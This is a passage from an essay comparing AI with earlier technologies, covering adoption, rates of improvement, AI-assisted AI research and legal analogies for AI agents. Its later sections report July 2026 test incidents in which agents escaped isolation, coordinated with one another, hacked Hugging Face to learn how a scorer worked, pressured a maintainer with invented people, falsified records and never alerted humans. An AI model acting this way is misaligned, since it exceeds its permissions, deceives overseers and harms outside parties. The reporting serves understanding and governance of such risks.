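They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly and to be suspicious of the next developer.

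Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their thesis in November 2025, in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. The history of electricity is a guide to AI as long as AI needs people to build a process around it, and the two sides disagree mainly about how long that will last.

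### Ding on national advantage

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country can lead in invention and still fall behind if spreading a technology takes longer than inventing it. In the rival theory, countries rise by dominating new industries and taking most of the profits. If that were right, Germany, which led in chemicals, should have gained the most from the inventions of the late nineteenth century, and Japan, which led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, should have overtaken the United States in the late twentieth.

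Neither did. Ding credits America's success in the first period to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and in the second to the spread of computers. In both periods the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs. The study is more convincing because it includes Japan, a challenger that failed to overtake the leader, rather than only countries that rose.

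By this argument, a lead of a few months on AI tests, like the one people feared losing after DeepSeek's R1, matters less than the number of firms able to use a good model. Ding has also found that China ranks much lower at spreading technologies through its economy than it does in research. But he is explaining economic power over several decades. A government worried about cyberattacks next year has more reason to care who has the strongest model. And if AI could do the work of those ordinary engineers, having trained so many of them would be less of an advantage.

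### Who uses AI, and what has changed

By the usual measure, AI has spread faster than its predecessors. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. ChatGPT was available in most of the world almost immediately, and by October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by August 2024. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent of people three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and the internet had reached the same share after two years.

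Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons ignore cost and intensity of use. An early IBM computer cost more than $1,500, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. People can also count as users after asking for one recipe. When Bick, Blandin and Deming repeated their survey in August 2025, about 55 per cent of adults had used generative AI, but workers spent only about 6 per cent of their working hours using it. That share was rising, and was already large for a product less than three years old. Comin's later work with Martí Mestieri makes the distinction between adoption and intensity more important. They found that poor countries had been getting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, while the gap between them in intensity of use had grown.

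Adoption figures for firms are lower and harder to compare over time. The US Census Bureau first asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that did rose from under 4 per cent in late 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. Joining the two series would suggest that adoption nearly doubled in a few weeks. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Most of these firms are small, and a yes can mean that one employee uses a chatbot.

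Large firms have gone further. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits. The flat figure could mean that firms are at the bottom of a J-curve, or that they are buying AI faster than they can profit from it.

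Programming is the best place to look for the next stage, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. Adopters added far more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code stayed more complicated and drew more warnings from automatic checks.

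This looks like group drive. One step gets much faster, while the steps around it, such as reviewing code, testing it and finding people who want the product, don't change. But the data in both studies lag behind the newest tools, and downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a firm may use AI to write software that nobody outside the firm downloads.

### Can AI do its own reorganising?

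Managers and engineers took decades to work out how to reorganise factories around the electric motor, which could not help them do it. The same was true of steam engines and computers. AI can already do some of this work. An agent can write the software that connects a new system to an old one, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. If reorganisation caused most of the delay in the past, the delay could be much shorter for AI because it can help with reorganisation.

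AI may also speed up invention. Crafts argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) that the Industrial Revolution mattered most as the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run without rapid productivity growth at first. AI could do the same by making research more productive, and its developers already use it in their own research. Garfinkel accepts in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that earlier general-purpose technologies worked gradually, but thinks that AI able to replace human labour in most domains would have only two close precedents, the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. Robin Hanson used the same two in his forecast.

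The best reply is that thinking takes up only part of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of them in research and six in clinical trials and approval. If AI makes the research four times faster, the total falls to seven years. If AI makes the research instantaneous, the drug still takes six. The same applies to power stations, which need planning permission and have to be built, and to banks, whose regulators want to know who is responsible for a decision. David listed new legal and regulatory arrangements and new habits of mind among the changes that a general-purpose technology needs, and legislators still have to pass any law that an AI system drafts.

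This form of the reply is convincing for drugs and buildings, but less so for work done entirely on computers. Some of the slow steps could also cause less delay. Better research might send fewer bad drugs into trials, and legislators can shorten an approval process if they think the benefits justify it. New firms may matter most, because a company that starts with AI has no old process to replace. Similarly, much of the gain from electricity in the 1920s came when owners built new plants instead of fitting motors into old ones.

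Makrehchi proposes a test that could help settle the matter. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, AI is following the old pattern, but if changes overwhelm them within months, it isn't. By October 2026 the figures on firms looked more like the old pattern, but they are mostly evidence about productive use. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from AI, whereas a criminal using AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to reorganise anything.

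## How fast AI improves, and earlier technologies that sped up their own development

A government that spends five years writing rules for a slow-moving technology can expect the products to be much the same when the rules are finished. That precedent may fail for a technology that changes fast enough, however similar the two are in other ways. AI is improving faster than any earlier technology on some measures, as people often say, but many comparisons use different kinds of measure, setting a price against a test score. Some people also expect AI progress to speed up further because AI has begun to help with its own development, as several older technologies did.

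### Comparing rates of improvement

The best long records for older technologies are of cost. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors to Japanese beer, and described each with the equation:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost of one unit after t years, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the product gets cheaper. For transistors μ was −0.50, so each year a dollar bought e^0.50, or 1.65, times as many as the year before. For solar modules, the yearly factor has been only about 1.1 since 1980. Their prices fell faster before then, and between 1956 and 2013 they became about 2,330 times cheaper.

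The closest equivalent for AI is the price of a fixed capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Even the low end of that range is far faster than the rate for transistors. But a cheaper new model that matches an old one on a test may be worse at things the test leaves out, and the price of using the best available model has not fallen at these rates.

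Another measure is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that centre on a threefold improvement a year. Training a model to match GPT-2, an early model, became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. DNA sequencing got cheaper at nearly that rate, so AI's improvement on this measure is fast but has a precedent.

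The most quoted figures on AI progress measure what the best models can do. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days from 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and others put the recent doubling time at about four months.

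The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage increase is meaningless. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that developers would gain roughly 14 points if they kept the same methods but used nine times as much computing power in training.

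| Measure | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of American nuclear electricity | 0.9 times (it rose) |
| Cost of solar modules | 1.1 times |
| Cost of transistors | 1.65 times |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | 2.3 times |
| Computing power to train AI to a fixed level | about 3 times (estimates run from 1.5 to 10) |
| Price of a fixed AI benchmark score | 9 to 900 times |
| METR time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.6 times |
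| METR time horizon, recent | 8 times (four-month doubling) to 17 times (89-day doubling) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points |

The time horizon can't be compared directly with the price of a transistor. Two transistors do twice the work of one, but a model that can handle a four-hour task isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one that can handle a two-hour task. It may be worth far more if the jobs people need done take three hours. A 50 per cent success rate is useless for some jobs and enough for others, such as searching for software flaws, where a failed attempt does little harm.

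The latest horizons are also hard to measure. METR's January 2026 test had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Changing the mix of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57 per cent. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. When a model passes nearly every long task, the results cannot show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

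### How far a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting costs that were already on record. If a technology has m years of data and yearly noise K, the typical error in the logarithm of its cost τ years ahead is about:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it becomes the larger one when the forecast covers more years than the data. For transistors, K was 0.24, so a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if based on 38 years of data, and 3.7 if based on five. Transistor prices fell about 150-fold in a typical decade, so either forecast would have been useful. The 89-day doubling time for AI came from about two years of data, so it is a weak basis for predicting 2030.

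Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of the 66 products, including nuclear electricity, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen. Their results therefore show that trends tend to continue in technologies that are already improving. AI is one such technology, but the results are not evidence that a new technology will start to improve.

Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. A 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues found the two about equally good at forecasting, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows steadily over time. The difference would matter for AI if investment fell, because only Moore's law implies that progress would continue regardless.

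### Sudden jumps

Some technologies have also suddenly improved much faster than their past trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 trends for AI Impacts and found ten events that each brought more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have. Explosives, for example, went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

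Grace was searching for jumps, so the ten she found can't serve as a base rate. The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expects. The 1850s steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady growth trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating trend for British warships.

The causes of the jumps are more useful to know than the number. In 1919 an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Anyone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump. AI could produce similar jumps where a job has value only when a model can do all of it, so it would help regulators to track which abilities are still missing as well as the overall score.

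### How far AI moved while the EU legislated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months later. The number of doublings in that time is the number of months divided by the doubling time:

63.4 / 7 = 9.1 doublings, or about 530-fold

63.4 / 4 = 15.9 doublings, or about 59,000-fold

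The second figure is too high, because the four-month doubling time describes only recent years. A doubling time of seven months until the end of 2023 and four months after that gives 12.4 doublings, or an increase of about 5,000-fold. Over the same 63 months, at their historical rates, transistors would have become 14 times cheaper and solar modules 41 per cent cheaper.

This does not mean that AI became 5,000 times more dangerous or useful, and firms have adopted it far more slowly than it has improved. But legislators had to add specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations because the original proposal had none, a problem that a law on solar panels would probably not have had.

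Fixed numbers in a law go out of date especially quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 calculations to train in 2024 would take a twenty-seventh of that in 2027, well below the threshold. It helps that the Commission can change the threshold. A duty to assess serious risks doesn't go out of date in the same way. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good reason not to copy an older regime's technical limits or timetable, but a weaker reason not to copy its institutions.

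### Steam engines, machine tools and chips

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". People now call the process recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and in that sense the process has precedents.

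From 1712, Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners reach more coal, and that coal fuelled more engines. But pumping was only one part of mining. Men still cut the coal by hand, and deeper seams needed more pumping and longer haulage. Better machines mostly made up for worse seams, and Farmer and Lafond found that the price of American coal had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend.

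Machine tools came closer to reproducing themselves. Around 1800 the engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that could cut accurate screws, and an accurate screw could guide the cutter of the next lathe. But a lathe copies the faults in its own screw into the screws it cuts, so each gain in accuracy needed a skilled worker to find and correct them. Other parts of the machine could also limit progress. Around 1900 a new kind of steel let cutters run several times faster, but many existing machines were too weak to use it, and manufacturers had to redesign them.

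Computers are the closest precedent, because they help design new computers. Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of their first microprocessor largely by hand in 1971, whereas nobody could place the billions on a modern chip without software. Yet the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades without speeding up, and each doubling took more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming, in medicine and across the American economy.

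### When a loop keeps accelerating

A simple model shows what would have to be different for AI. Let A be the level of the technology and R the effort going into research:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If it is below 1, holding effort constant makes percentage growth slow down, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort helps. Now suppose the technology does some of its own research, so that effort rises as A^k. Substituting this for R gives:

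dA/dt = A^(φ + kλ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ + kλ − 1). This rate rises with A only if φ + kλ exceeds 1. At exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. Below 1, the technology still improves, but its growth rate falls, and each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ − kλ) times as long as the one before.

If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the sum is 0.8. Starting from A = 1, the first doubling takes about nine months and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes about two years and seven months. If k is 1.6 instead, the sum is 1.2. The first doubling then takes about eight months, each later one takes 13 per cent less time, and A becomes infinite in the equation after five years.

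The chip industry resembles the first case. Doubling every two years means growing about 35 per cent a year, and Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold rise in researchers over four decades is about 7 per cent a year. If λ is 1 and growth is steady, the sum is 1 − 0.07/0.35, or 0.8. That number already includes the help chip designers got from better computers, because Bloom and colleagues counted research spending in terms of people. So the chip loop was real, but it needed more and more researchers to keep going.

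No real process grows to infinity. A feedback loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Once AI has improved the parts of training it can help with, the other parts limit further gains, much as clinical trials would delay a new drug. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, gives an example in which each gain in a machine's intelligence adds so little to its ability to design the next machine that growth is barely faster than linear.

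### AI doing AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues applied this kind of model to AI. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have each been roughly tripling every year. The loop then sustains itself if one extra ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points of progress since February 2025, which gives about 9 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point has been rising.

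Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The productivity figure could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting 1.4 into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives about 2 per cent a point, roughly a seventh of what the loop would need to sustain itself.

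Self-reported productivity is especially suspect. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet the company said it had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. These reports could both be true, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

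In November METR published the first detailed outside check, after its staff had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it.

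That is stronger evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The result also depends on which models METR included. With models from every developer, the speed-up was 1.4 times. The scores came from Anthropic, and the employees' latest estimate of their own productivity, a twelvefold gain, came from informal polls and interviews.

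Anthropic's earlier public account now looks too cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote in a statement that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

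Independent evidence on whole research projects is less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that judging which results were worth having was harder for the agents than writing the code. Maudslay's lathes had a similar limit, since they could cut a screw but not detect its faults.

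The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts their argument with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is like mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems in about three years. The comparison is strongest for work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, where a fair test may take months and a lot of computing power.

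A doubling of pace also doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which finds much the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues, concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the threshold has been crossed. Extra staff and chips can speed up progress without any loop, while a loop above the threshold may look slow at first if each new model takes months to train. A better test is whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. To apply that test, outsiders would need to know how much each company spends on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for its own research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the last of these, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding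 had grown 100-fold in six months.

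## AI agents and precedents drawn from tools

Steam engines, lathes and electric motors are tools, and their effects depend on the decisions of the person using them. A lathe can injure its operator, but the operator decides what it cuts. An AI agent chooses steps that its user never specified. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user sets the goal and the budget, and the agent chooses nearly everything else, including what to sell and perhaps which rules to bend.

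The line between tools and agents isn't sharp. A 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions and concluded that systems differ in how independently they act, how much they can affect, how complex their goals are and how many kinds of tasks they can do. A driverless taxi acts without a human but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but can't act until someone connects it to other software.

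For comparisons with older technologies, it helps to split agency into four abilities: pursuing a goal, planning, acting unprompted and adapting to obstacles. A thermostat pursues a goal and acts unprompted, but it can't plan or adapt, so it runs the heating all night if someone leaves a window open.

### What rules for tools take for granted

Rules for tools are mostly based on the assumptions that the user is responsible for what happens, that every failure is either misuse or malfunction, and that a device stays where it is left. Each ability that makes up agency weakens at least one of these assumptions.

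When an agent plans its own steps, its user is less responsible for them, because people can't easily answer for steps they neither chose nor foresaw. An agent that acts unprompted may keep working after its user has gone home, whereas a parked car does nothing until someone starts it. An agent that adapts to obstacles can also fail in a way that is neither misuse nor malfunction. The user may set a harmless task and the software may run without a fault, yet the agent does harm because the harmful route was the one that worked. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A saw guard only has to prevent accidents, but because an agent pursues a goal, a barrier around it may have to withstand a search for gaps.

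### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Some found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face.

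Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that an automatic scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

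Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account. METR found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent tried to do so.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious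 code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents hadn't broken out of anything.

Both incidents show agents pursuing an assigned task by means that nobody had chosen for them, and continuing when they met obstacles. The incidents are much weaker evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as interested in getting credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. To gain information for the others, some agents ran experiments likely to end their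 own runs, which is evidence against the idea that they cared most about survival.

METR's remit didn't cover how the agents came to behave this way or whether they would have done something worse. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. AISI couldn't tell when its agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real. The counts don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because both organisations had removed some of the usual safeguards and some of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

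### Working animals and their keepers

People have long lived with things that act on their own, and animals are the oldest example. England's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage it does, with some exceptions, however careful the keeper was. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press gives the example of an elephant that stumbles and breaks something, for which its keeper must pay even though it never escaped. Keepers of other animals are liable under narrower conditions, such as when they knew that their particular animal had an abnormal and dangerous trait.

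*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a similar law for AI agents, with the user as keeper. But the user may be the wrong person to hold liable. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that strict liability assumes somebody can control the source of danger. A user controls an agent's task and permissions, but the developer controls its training and most of its safeguards. The keeper could also be neither a developer nor an ordinary user, as when AISI ran Anthropic's model with the filters off. A law could make each party liable for the part it controls.

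Liability was only one check on animals. Keepers also had fences, harnesses and long experience of what a normal horse or dog does. AI has counterparts to fences, but an AI agent, unlike an animal, can read about how it is being contained or tested. OpenAI's agents had read the published paper describing their test. Experience is harder to replace because developers release new models every few months, and what people learned from earlier models may not apply to them. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

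### Employees and what they can lose

Employees resemble AI agents more closely, since they plan, use their discretion and sometimes do things their employer would forbid. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal delegates work and the agent carries it out. In a simple version, a worker gains g from breaking a rule, has a probability p of being caught and loses L if caught. A self-interested worker obeys if:

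p × L > g

An employer can raise p by watching more closely and L by paying enough to make the job worth keeping. Prison and a ruined reputation raise L further, and most people also have a conscience.

It isn't clear what L, the loss from being caught, would be for an AI agent. Dismissal means little to an agent that will risk its own run to help others. OpenAI's agents did try to avoid disqualification, but they did so by trying to lower p, the chance of being caught. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the cases it saw were small tests. Human fraudsters also falsify records, but they have colleagues who might report them, whereas none of these agents reported anything.

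Kolt doubts that monitoring will make up the difference, because AI agents work very fast, in great numbers, and make decisions that people can't interpret. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem, and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. But developers can read a model's written reasoning and test the same model a thousand times before releasing it, which employers can't do with workers. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. This is the company's own claim, made in hindsight, but it suggests that a high p is achievable if developers pay for it.

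The law of employment and agency is harder to transfer. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the principal and the agent must both be persons in law, which an AI system isn't. A legislature could still borrow the rule that employers answer for what employees do in the course of their work. But it should be wary of the exception for an employee who is "on a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. A developer could use that exception to argue that it was less to blame the more bizarrely its agent behaved.

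Human agents also owe loyalty to the principal, a duty that, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have neglected. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent posted "GO", whereas a human employee who took orders from a stranger in this way would soon be fired.

### Companies that outgrew their charters

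The East India Company shows what can happen when the people in charge are far away. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its directors in London generally wanted profits rather than territory, but a letter to India took about six months, so its officers there made their own decisions and often enriched themselves. After a victory at Plassey in 1757 the company came to control Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army larger than Britain's. Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes, but Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, still conquered large territories there.

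The East India Company's dependence on the British state eventually restrained it. It needed a government loan in the early 1770s, which gave Parliament an opening to regulate it, and it had to renew its charter about every 20 years. Even so, the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion. AI developers also depend on things that governments can influence, such as chips, electricity and permission to sell, so a state could restrain a developer much sooner if it wanted to. But even a short delay can be a problem with AI, because agents work so quickly. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led to the discovery of the breach came on 19 July. The East India Company is also an unrepresentative case, chosen for its outcome, since most chartered companies never ruled anyone.

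Modern corporations are the best evidence that law can govern powerful agents that aren't human. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, pay damages and be dissolved. It also has to act through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would lose much of that check on its conduct. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that an autonomous system could come close to having some of a legal person's powers, because a company can bind itself by agreement to follow an algorithm's decisions. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI itself is currently property, with no legal duties or liability. Making an AI liable would help victims only if it had money to pay them.

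### Introduced species

In 1935 Australian officials imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released their young in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across much of northern Australia, poisoning native predators that ate them. The harm came from neither misuse nor malfunction, and once the toads had spread, they had no keeper to hold responsible.

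Predators, disease and climate keep most species in check, and many introduced species die out. Where those checks are missing, people's best chance to intervene is before release. Before Australia released a South American moth in 1926 to control prickly pear cactus, scientists tested whether it would attack other plants. The moth cleared the cactus from huge areas. The equivalent for AI is testing before deployment, although the July incidents happened during testing.

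AI agents still depend on computers that people own and can switch off. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. As long as people can shut agents down this way, the cane toad is a poor analogy for AI. The analogy would be better if agents could keep themselves running on machines that nobody was watching. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, adds that property law relies on tracing things to their owners, which self-replicating AI would make harder.

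### The case for treating agents as products

Some people will find all these comparisons too exotic. They see agency as a design choice and an AI agent as a product whose maker can be sued. This view fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will stay in control of AI, and there is good evidence for it. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company had also "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which sounds like ordinary corporate negligence. Courts already have ways to deal with products that act on their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that in cases about self-driving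 cars, courts treat the car as an object and divide the blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain.

This is convincing about who should pay, but it works less well when nobody knows whose product did the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and found out only because OpenAI investigated and came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in, and the agents aren't persons who can be charged.

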